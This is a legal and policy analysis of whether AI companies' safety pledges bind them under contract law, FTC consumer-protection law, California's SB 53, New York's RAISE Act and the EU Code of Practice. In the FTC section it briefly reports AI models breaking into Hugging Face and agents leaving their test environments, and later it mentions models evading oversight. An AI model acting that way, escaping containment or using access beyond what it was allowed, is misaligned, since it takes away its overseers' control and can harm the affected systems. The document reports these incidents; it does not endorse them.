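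Han and colleagues then allowed the developers to agree in advance to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and if one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow the offender down. When the chance of disaster was 60%, agreements backed by punishment led to less unsafe behaviour than punishment alone, for most of the punishment strengths they tried. But when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers accepted the agreement and then broke it.

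Voluntary promises work in this model because a developer can choose whether to sign an agreement but can't change it afterward. By contrast, a company usually writes its safety framework alone and can change it later. The model also assumes that others can see when a developer breaks a promise, which is often untrue of promises about internal AI models.

Developers that never sign go unpunished in the model. Critics of AI companies can create a similar imbalance if they attack a company for weakening its promises more harshly than they attack rivals that promised little. That could discourage companies from making promises. In the model, though, developers that don't sign are still at a disadvantage, because one of the most successful strategies is to take precautions only with a partner that has also signed.

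Restraint may also be possible without a formal agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but only slowing down is stable when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

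A promise without legal force could be most useful in this middle range. If each firm would rather slow down as long as the other does too, a public statement could help them both settle on slowing down, even if they remained free to change their minds. But each firm must be able to tell quickly when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh found that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until they deploy a model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

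## Contract law and the law on misleading statements

In the United States, two general bodies of law could supply a penalty that might make a company keep a burdensome promise, even without a statute on AI. Contract law lets people enforce some promises made to them, and consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead the public. Contract law varies somewhat from state to state, and California's matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

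### What turns a statement into a contract

American courts generally look for three things before they enforce a promise as a contract:

- a promisee, meaning someone to whom the company made the promise and who could reasonably take it as a commitment
- consideration, meaning something the promisee gives in exchange, such as money, work or a promise in return
- terms definite enough for a court to tell whether the company broke them

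Suppose a company agrees to supply a bank with AI models for three years, and the contract requires an outside laboratory to test every model the company supplies. All three elements are present, and the word "every" covers later models. If the company delivers an untested model in the second year, the bank can sue.

If the company only publishes the same sentence on its website, each element is in doubt. The company is addressing everyone, nobody has paid for the promise in particular, and a short public statement may not specify what counts as a test. In 2004, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a contract claim by passengers of Northwest Airlines, which had given passenger records to NASA despite a privacy policy on its website. The court held that a broad statement of policy was not a contract, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read the policy. Other courts have been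 more willing to enforce website policies, especially when a customer agreement refers to them. A customer is therefore safest if the pledge is written into the contract.

### Illusory promises and changes of terms

Contract law has a doctrine similar to Habryka's argument that a policy that a company can freely amend is not a commitment. An illusory promise sounds like a promise but leaves the speaker free to do as they like, as in "I will buy your car if I feel like it." It binds nobody and can't serve as consideration for the other side's promise.

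*Harris v. Blockbuster*, decided by a federal court in Texas in 2009, shows how a power to amend can have this effect. Blockbuster's online terms required customers to take disputes to arbitration, but also allowed the company to change the terms at any time, with or without notice. When customers sued over the sharing of their film rentals on Facebook, the court refused to send the case to arbitration. Blockbuster had never tried to change the rules for a dispute that had already begun, but nothing in the terms stopped it from doing so, and the court held that this made its own promise to arbitrate illusory.

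A modest limit on the power to amend can be enough to avoid that result. In 2002, the Texas Supreme Court enforced an arbitration programme that the engineering company Halliburton could amend, because Halliburton had to give employees ten days' notice and could not apply changes to disputes it already knew about.

The limit in the Halliburton case gives poor protection to a pledge about future models because it covers only events that have already happened. A company could satisfy this rule by giving notice and changing its pledge only for later releases, and still remove the promise from every successor model.

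California's Supreme Court went further in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company had told its managers that it would find them other positions if their jobs disappeared. It said it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. The company ended the policy in 1992, and the court considered whether it could do so even without such a change. The court held, four to three, that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned. The majority did not consider the promise illusory, because it bound the company while the policy was in force. The dissenting judges would have held Pacific Bell to the condition it had chosen.

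The White House pledges have a similar structure, because the companies intend to keep them until regulations on the same issues come into force. Even if those pledges were contracts, a California company might be able to end them before then, provided it gave reasonable notice. *Asmus* would be less helpful to a company that published a weaker policy and put it into effect the same day.

*Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) also depended on whether a customer had notice of changes to his contract. Talk America bought a telephone business from AOL, then posted new terms on its website that added charges and an arbitration clause. Joe Douglas used the service for four more years and said he wasn't told of the changes. A federal appeals court held that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new terms, and that Douglas could not have accepted an offer he didn't know about. So a company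 can't remove a safety pledge from a customer's contract by editing a web page without telling the customer. It would be in a much stronger position if it emailed customers a month in advance, because courts often treat continued use after notice as consent.

### Reliance and third parties

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it. In California, a claimant has to show that the promise was clear, that they relied on it, that their reliance was reasonable and foreseeable, and that it caused a loss. The court can limit the remedy to what fairness requires, for example by awarding only what the claimant spent in relying on the promise.

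In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted, and a Yahoo executive assured her that she would handle it personally. The appeals court let Barnes pursue a claim based on that assurance. It said that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been clear enough to support a claim, and that a company can easily avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound. A published safety framework looks more like the general policy than the executive's assurance.

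People outside a contract can sometimes enforce it as third-party beneficiaries. In California, they have to show that they would benefit from the contract, that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. If an AI company hired a laboratory to test its next five models, the public would be safer, but the parties probably did not intend to let any member of the public sue over a missed test. The doctrine also requires a contract, so it can't make a bare pledge enforceable.

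### Four claimants

Suppose a company publishes a policy on its website with this pledge: "An outside laboratory will test all our future frontier models before release." The policy also lets the company amend it at any time. Eighteen months later, without changing the pledge, the company releases a frontier model that no outside laboratory has tested.

| Claimant | What it did because of the pledge | Loss |
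|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Signed a three-year contract at $1.2 million a year, when a rival offered a similar service for $1 million | $200,000 a year |
| Employee | Left a job paying $400,000 a year for one at the company paying $320,000 | $80,000 a year |
| Rival company | Delayed its own model by two months to carry out similar tests | Lost sales |
| Government | Dropped a plan to require such tests by law | Weaker protection for the public |

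The business customer already has a contract, so its contract claim depends on whether the pledge is part of it. Many commercial contracts contain a clause making the signed document the entire agreement, which usually excludes promises on a website. Such a clause also makes it harder to argue that relying on the website was reasonable. If the contract incorporates the pledge, the customer has a strong claim. The $300,000 in extra payments over the remaining eighteen months would be a sensible starting point for damages.

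*Asmus* helps the employee a little, because the court treated an employer's policy as part of the employment contract. But that policy concerned the managers' own jobs, while this pledge concerns the company's products. The employee would do better to rely on what a recruiter said in person, particularly if it was that the company could not back out. California courts have awarded lost earnings to someone who left a secure job because of an unkept promise, so a court could measure a loss of $80,000 a year. The company's power to amend the pledge would still be a serious difficulty.

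The employee's case would be much stronger if the recruiter knew that the company had already decided to drop the pledge. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim by a man who said an employer had persuaded him to move across the country with promises it did not intend to keep. A company that is only discussing a possible change, as Anthropic was by January 2025, is in a different position from one that is hiding a decision.

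The rival gave the company nothing in exchange for the pledge and was not its intended audience. The rival might have a stronger claim if both companies had signed a joint document such as the September 2026 accord, because each could say it made its promise in exchange for the other's. But courts do not enforce an agreement when the parties have shown that they don't intend it to be legally binding. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it was not meant to be legally binding, and officials announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

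The rival could instead use the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and advertising. It lets a business sue over false advertising that reduces its sales or damages its reputation, even if the advertiser made no promise to that business. If the company kept advertising that a laboratory tests all its models, the rival could try to show that customers had chosen the company for that reason.

The government has the weakest contract claim. It offered nothing definite in exchange, and courts are reluctant to treat a decision about whether to legislate as part of a bargain. The White House was planning an executive order and legislation when it announced the 2023 pledges, so it would be hard to argue that the government had agreed not to regulate. A government can still pass a law or write the pledge into its purchasing contracts, though members of the public could not normally enforce those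 contracts as beneficiaries.

### The case for enforcement by the FTC

Consumer protection law avoids several of these problems. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that favours limited regulation, explains in comments to the agency that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't need a contract or consideration. It also doesn't have to show that the statement deceived a particular customer (Free Press, 2026).

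The law firm Kelley Drye made the most direct argument that this law covers AI pledges in its commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, published soon after the July 2023 announcement. Senior officials of seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act when a company breaks a promise to consumers, including one to follow voluntary principles. It had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Kelley Drye conceded that much of the White House text was vague, but considered at least the promises to test models and report their capabilities and limitations specific enough to enforce.

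The FTC also judges a statement by its "net impression" on an ordinary consumer. The July scope clause leaves many models out of the testing promise, but the White House's summary for the public described the promise more simply, as a commitment to test systems before releasing them. An ordinary reader of the summary would expect the companies to test each important new model. The FTC could argue that this broader impression is what counts, even for a successor model that the scope clause excludes.

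The comparison with the data-transfer programmes is less persuasive than it looks. In a typical data-transfer case, the FTC could check whether a company had let its certification lapse. To decide whether a company tested a model adequately, it would have to judge technical work that experts dispute, though a complete failure to test would be a much easier case. It could also be hard to show that the White House pledges were material, meaning likely to influence customers' choices, because many people who use a chatbot have never heard of them. A company that mentions its safety testing when selling to hospitals or banks would find it harder to argue that the tests did not influence anyone's choice.

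Deception law also works better against a broken pledge than an amended one. If a company publicly withdraws its testing pledge and then releases an untested model, consumers who know of the withdrawal are not misled. To challenge the withdrawal, the FTC would usually have to show that the company hid the change or that the change was unfair.

### Quiet and retroactive changes

In January 2024, the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises about customers' data. The warning covered promises in promotional materials, terms of service and online marketplaces, "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. It would therefore cover such a promise in a post announcing a model.

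A month later, the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) addressed companies that quietly change their terms in order to use old data for AI. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* quotes its warning that a firm that "reneges on its user privacy commitments risks running afoul of the law". Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) explains that a company that collected data under one set of promises cannot release itself from them without its customers' consent, so an edit they are unlikely to notice is not enough. The FTC's posts are guidance and do not create new law, but they rest on earlier cases.

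The leading case is *Gateway Learning* (2004). The company, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting that information, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children, to marketers. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the new version to information it already had. The FTC alleged that the original promise had become deceptive and that applying the new policy retroactively was unfair. Under the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to apply such changes to previously collected data without consent.

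The reasoning applies very well to a promise not to train on customers' data. Suppose a company makes this promise in 2025, collects a million conversations, and changes its policy in 2026. The promise still bars it from training on those conversations, even if it would use them only for a new model, because the promise protects the conversations whichever model the company trains. Anthropic acted consistently with this reasoning in 2025, when it began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and applied the change only to new chats and to old ones that users resumed.

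Safety pledges fit the case less well, because customers have not usually handed over anything that a later model would misuse. But they may have paid in advance or built their business around a service. *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988) is more useful to them. Orkin, a pest-control company, had promised customers they could renew their lifetime guarantees for a fixed annual fee, then raised the fee for more than 200,000 of them. An appeals court agreed with the FTC that this was unfair, even though nobody had shown that Orkin intended to deceive when it made the promise.

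To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Orkin's customers had already paid for treatment and could not get the same guarantee elsewhere at the old price. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can cancel when the company drops a safety pledge. A hospital that has spent two years building its records system around the same models has a better argument that it couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, but it would still need to show that the missing tests caused or were likely to cause substantial injury.

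### The FTC's position in 2026

Under President Trump, the FTC at first became more cautious about AI cases. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented in 2024 when the agency penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing the developer of a general tool for how other people might misuse it, and the FTC had cancelled the order by the end of 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. That objection doesn't apply to a broken pledge, which concerns the developer's own statements, but it suggests Ferguson would be more interested in cases with demonstrated harm.

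His emphasis changed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 25 September he said that existing consumer protection law applied to companies whose AI agents cause harm. Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The investigation, opened that summer, also covers METR and reportedly focuses on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

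Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major US regulatory action since the incidents. The inquiry began before the companies signed the September accord, so breaches of the accord can't have prompted it. Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless argues that the FTC can enforce the accord if the companies break it. His argument is sound in principle, for the same reasons as in 2023, though Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

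In July 2026, the FTC also issued a proposed policy statement, by a vote of 2–0, on companies that steer their AI models' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI law as an example of a state rule that might push companies to do this, and argued that federal law overrides such a rule where the two conflict. The official notice, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), set a comment deadline of 31 July but no date for the policy to take effect.

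The proposal's reasoning is relevant to safety pledges, although the proposal isn't about them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their products for years as tools that give the best available answer, and it treats this marketing as a representation to consumers. If general marketing creates expectations about each new model, a specific statement about testing future models should too. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows that, under the proposal, a company may avoid deception by clearly disclosing that its model has different aims than consumers would expect. By the same logic, a company could announce that an older safety pledge does not cover its latest model.

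ICLE criticized the proposal, arguing that the FTC may have no viable case because OpenAI, Anthropic and others warn users in their terms that answers may be wrong. It also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects a company's choices about what its model says. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) went further and asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, but accepted that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing and claims about security.

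These objections are much weaker against a case about a safety pledge. A warning that answers may be inaccurate does not contradict a statement that a laboratory has tested the model. The FTC would examine what the company told customers about its own conduct, which is ordinary commercial speech, and would not judge the model's answers.

### Promises that outlast a change of owner

The FTC has also dealt with promises that a later owner of a business or technology did not want to keep. In 1994 the chipmaker National Semiconductor wanted its technology included in a new computer networking standard, so it promised the IEEE, a standards body, that it would license the technology for a single $1,000 fee to anyone who asked. The IEEE adopted the technology. National later sold the patents to Vertical Networks, which transferred them to Negotiated Data Solutions, or N-Data. Both companies knew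 of the promise but demanded far more money from manufacturers that could no longer easily avoid the standard.

In 2008 the FTC alleged that this was unfair, and N-Data agreed to offer the $1,000 licence before suing anyone over the patents. The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two. The majority stressed that breaking a licensing promise would not usually be illegal, and that the industry's dependence on a common standard made this case different. The chairman, Deborah Majoras, dissented and objected to using a consumer protection law to protect large, sophisticated computer makers. The case was settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

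When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote to both companies about WhatsApp's promises not to use people's data for advertising. She warned that WhatsApp had to keep those promises after the purchase, and that the companies needed users' consent before they used already collected data in a materially different way. For data collected later, she only recommended giving people a choice.

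Despite the letter, WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would share phone numbers and other information with Facebook, and gave existing users thirty days to opt out of having that information used for advertising. Privacy groups complained to the FTC, but the agency brought no public case over the change. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the merger review, when Facebook had said that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. The fine did not depend on any promise to users.

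Replacing an AI model raises almost the reverse of the problem in N-Data, where the same patent passed to a new owner and the FTC had to decide whether the promise passed with it. When OpenAI replaces a model, the asset is new but the owner is the same. A claimant relying on a pledge about "all future models" therefore has an easier task, because the company that made the promise still exists and nobody has to show that the duty passed to someone else. N-Data offers little help with a pledge about one named model, because applying that pledge to a later model would be like requiring National to license its next invention for $1,000 as well.

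The parallel is closer when a pledge describes a technology or an ability. National had only applied for patents when it made its offer, but the offer covered the technology, so it extended to the patents granted later. A company that promises to keep certain filters on any model able to help with biological weapons has likewise tied its promise to an ability that later models may share. The argument might also work when a company makes a new model by training an older one further, although a court would have to decide how much of the older model remains.

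In N-Data, dependence on the technology mattered at least as much as the wording of the promise. Suppose a hospital association recommends one company's models because the company has promised to keep the same safety filters on every later version at no extra charge. Hospitals then spend years building systems that work only with those models, and the company starts charging heavily for the filters. This would resemble N-Data much more than an ordinary revision of a safety framework would, because outsiders relied on the promise when they chose the technology and then could not easily switch.

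AI companies and their models can also change hands. In a merger, the surviving company generally takes over the old company's contracts. A buyer of selected assets usually does not take over the seller's obligations unless it agrees to, with exceptions such as when the sale is a way to escape those obligations. If a failing company sold its model weights, a buyer who knew of its safety pledges might face an argument based on N-Data. But the buyer could answer that the FTC's majority considered N-Data special because an industry standard depended on the commitment in that case, and no standard depended on the safety pledges.

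### Intentions, vague praise and proof of loss

To win a fraud claim over a broken promise, a person must usually show that the company did not intend to keep the promise when it made it. Such a claim over Anthropic's promise to pause would be hard to win, because the company could point to years of work on its policy as evidence that it had meant what it said. The FTC doesn't have to prove an intention to deceive, but the word "intend" in the White House pledges would still help a company argue that consumers should have expected its plans to change.

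Courts also disregard vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, by itself, an opinion that nobody could prove false. Published values can receive similar treatment. In 2017 another appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard investors, brought after the chief executive broke the company's published ethics code. The court reasoned that the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. A claim based on "We put safety first" would probably fail for the same reason, but "An outside laboratory tested this model" is a factual statement that could be true or false.

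Private claimants cannot sue under Section 5, which only the FTC can enforce. State consumer laws often allow private suits, but California's main law on unfair competition requires the person suing to have lost money or property. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label met this test if they would not otherwise have bought them. A subscriber who chose a model because of a false claim about testing could make the same argument. Someone who only uses the free version, or who never saw the claim, would have a much weaker case.

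A claim for breach of a valid contract can still fail if the claimant suffered no loss. JetBlue gave passenger data to a defence contractor despite its privacy policy. In 2005, a federal court in New York accepted that the policy might be part of a contract, but dismissed the passengers' claim because the breach had caused them no financial loss. Safety pledges are often meant to prevent a catastrophe that has only a small chance of happening. If an untested model causes no disaster, it is difficult to put a price on the risk it created.

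If the model injures someone, the victim may be able to sue for negligence without relying on a promise. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law, under which courts ask whether a company took reasonable care. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found tugboat owners at fault for not fitting working radios, even though most owners didn't have them. A company's abandoned testing pledge could help show that testing was feasible and that the company understood the danger. But "legal force" overstates this, because a court may consider a voluntary standard without treating every departure from it as negligence.

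The FTC's remedies are limited for a first offence. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the agency can't use its usual route to court to recover consumers' money, and it normally can't fine a company just for breaking Section 5. It can order the company to change its conduct, typically for twenty years, and seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 order.

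Such an order could protect the public against later models much better than the original pledge. The FTC could write it to cover every model the company releases, and the company could not change it on its own. The protection would still depend partly on politics, since a later commission can cancel an order, as the FTC under Ferguson did with Rytr's.

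## Statutes that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires every large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, whereas an FTC order applies to a company that has already misled people. New York's RAISE Act repeats most of SB 53's requirements, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice make a similar commitment. Under all three, the company writes its own framework, so the value of these rules for later models depends heavily on how easily the company can change it.

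### What the three texts require

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they and their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the company publishes | The framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | Same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, if necessary to deal with the risk |
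| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a term of the Code |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about compliance | Same | Fines for giving the Commission misleading information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

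California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a framework that applies to the developer's "frontier models" in general. A successor above the computing threshold is therefore covered as soon as it exists, whatever the company calls it. The thresholds exempt a start-up that has spent billions on training but sold very little. They also exempt a small model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if it outperforms last year's flagship.

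SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. But the law sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own, and a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. A California Assembly analysis describes a version that would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the enacted law does not require these audits. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let companies withhold their risk assessments of internal models from the public, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state's emergency services office now receives confidential summaries of those assessments.

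New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely but adds some requirements. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. They must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, help pay for that office, and renew the statement whenever a model changes owner. As in California, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework.

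The EU's arrangement is less direct. The Code is voluntary and creates no binding obligations (Paul, Weiss), but it describes one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories undertake to implement their frameworks, so the European Commission could treat a broken framework as a sign that a company had also broken the Act. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models that were on the market before the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

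### Whether a company may weaken its framework

Neither American law forbids a company from weakening its framework. Both require the company to review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it has thirty days to publish the new text and a justification. Neither law defines "material" or sets a standard for the justification, so a company could probably justify a weaker framework by saying that its competitors do less.

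The list of ten subjects limits this freedom slightly. A company can't delete its passage on outside testing, because the framework has to address that subject, but it could replace a promise to test every model with a statement that it decides case by case. New York's office may eventually tighten the process through its power to make rules implementing the Act. The Act's text suggests that the office might require companies to send it their frameworks, but doesn't clearly let it set minimum safeguards.

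The EU Code does set a minimum standard for frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the Code, signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and explain each update in a changelog. They may go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. At least once a year, they must assess whether the framework is adequate and record any times they didn't follow it, and why.

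Signatories also have to plan beyond their current models. For each of four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), a framework must define at least one measurable tier that the model has not reached and outline the safeguards that each tier would require. Anthropic dropped a comparable promise in March 2025, and OpenAI had no published standard for its Critical level when Astra reached it. The Code would require at least an outline from both companies, though it can be vague, and only the Commission's AI Office receives the full text.

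The term "state-of-the-art" gives an uncertain amount of protection. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what the providers of the most advanced models accept. If every leading company abandoned a safeguard, it would no longer be best practice. It might still be state of the art, because researchers could keep recommending it, but the Commission would have to argue that one company should do something none of its competitors did. The minimum is much more effective against a single company that falls behind the rest.

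### A change on day 0 and a release on day 10

Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory "will" test every frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons. On day 0, a Monday, the company changes "will" to "may". On day 10 it releases a new frontier model that only its own staff have tested.

| Day | California (and New York from 2027) | EU, for a signatory of the Code |
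|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company changes the clause and need not tell anyone yet | The same |
| 7 | Nothing due | Deadline for giving the AI Office the full new text |
| 10 | The public receives a report on the new model | The AI Office receives a report on the new model, or an interim one |
| 30 | Deadline for publishing the new framework and a justification | No fixed date for a public summary |
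| 31 | Nothing due | Deadline for the full model report, if the company sent an interim one |

The release is probably lawful in California, because the company has to follow its framework and the framework no longer requires the test. The report on day 10 must describe how far outsiders took part in assessing the model, so the public can learn on the day of release that no laboratory tested it. It might take another twenty days for the public to learn that the company had just removed the rule requiring a laboratory test.

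The release arguably breaks the law. SB 53 requires a company to write, follow and publish a single framework, and until the company posts the new text, the only published framework still contains "will". But the thirty-day allowance makes more sense if a change can take effect before the company publishes it. The ban on misleading statements is a firmer obstacle. If the company announced on day 10 that it had followed its framework, anyone who checked the website would conclude that a laboratory had tested the model. The company can avoid both problems by publishing the change and its reasons on day 0 and could then release the model ten days later with little legal risk.

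In the EU, the AI Office would know of the change three days before the release, but the company would still need outside testing because the Code itself requires independent evaluators, with limited exceptions. The change may also have come too late. Signatories must confirm their frameworks at least two weeks before they put a model on the market, and if that rule applies to updates, the company missed the deadline for this model by four days. But the rule appears in the part of the Code about creating a framework, so the company could reply that it already had one.

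The public in Europe might learn less than the public in California, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53 requires very little notice when a company changes its framework. Anthropic gave more notice than the law now requires even when it changed its security standard shortly before releasing Opus 4.

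### Two documents instead of one

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to these laws by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and was the first major company to explain how it would comply (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

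OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its highest tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risks unless it adds enough safeguards to reduce them, and it doesn't assign specific safeguards to each tier.

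So when Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, the promise to halt was in the voluntary document, not the one OpenAI had designated for SB 53. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would also be harder to make now, because the newer framework has no rule as specific as the one the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking.

The newer framework is broader in one respect. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI probably included it because the Code requires signatories to address manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, although the Code requires measurable ones. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain them.

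OpenAI's coverage of internal models looks too narrow for SB 53. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to these models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use in general, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Its voluntary policy has set thresholds for fewer dangers since version 3.0. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, still considers the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, Anthropic put its detailed commitments where they could not be legally enforced, leaving only vague ones that could be. She expected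 other companies to do the same, and OpenAI published its own second framework later that spring.

The companies' reasons for the split deserve some weight. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI points out that its two documents may define catastrophe differently and that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold. SB 53 covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

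The legal document probably has weaker consequences because a company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise in it but mostly not for breaking a vague one, not because its definitions differ. If the law forced a company to use a single framework, its lawyers might remove the ambitious parts. Two documents may therefore give the public more promises than one, but the most demanding promises are then the hardest to enforce.

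When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true only of commitments in that framework. Two months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The law's duty to publish a justification probably did not apply to that change, though Anthropic gave one anyway.

The label a company gives a document may not determine whether the company has to follow it. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies fit that description. The attorney general could argue that the companies have to follow them too, especially as OpenAI writes that its two documents "together" describe its practices. The companies could answer that the law requires only one framework and that they have designated one. They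 probably have the better argument on the duty to comply.

The ban on false statements is harder to avoid. It covers any materially misleading statement a frontier developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which document contains the underlying promise. A company that falsely announced that a new model had met every requirement of its voluntary policy could face a penalty under SB 53, even though the policy itself was not binding.

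### Enforcement

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was an early chance to test SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published its second framework, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the one OpenAI had to follow. When Nolan asked about the complaint, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

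The Midas Project couldn't take the dispute to court itself, because under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties. If the state did sue, OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous would help more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. This is because the ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, while the duty to follow a framework has no such exception. On the second charge, OpenAI would have to persuade the court that its reading of the framework was right, or ask for a small penalty because its mistake was honest.

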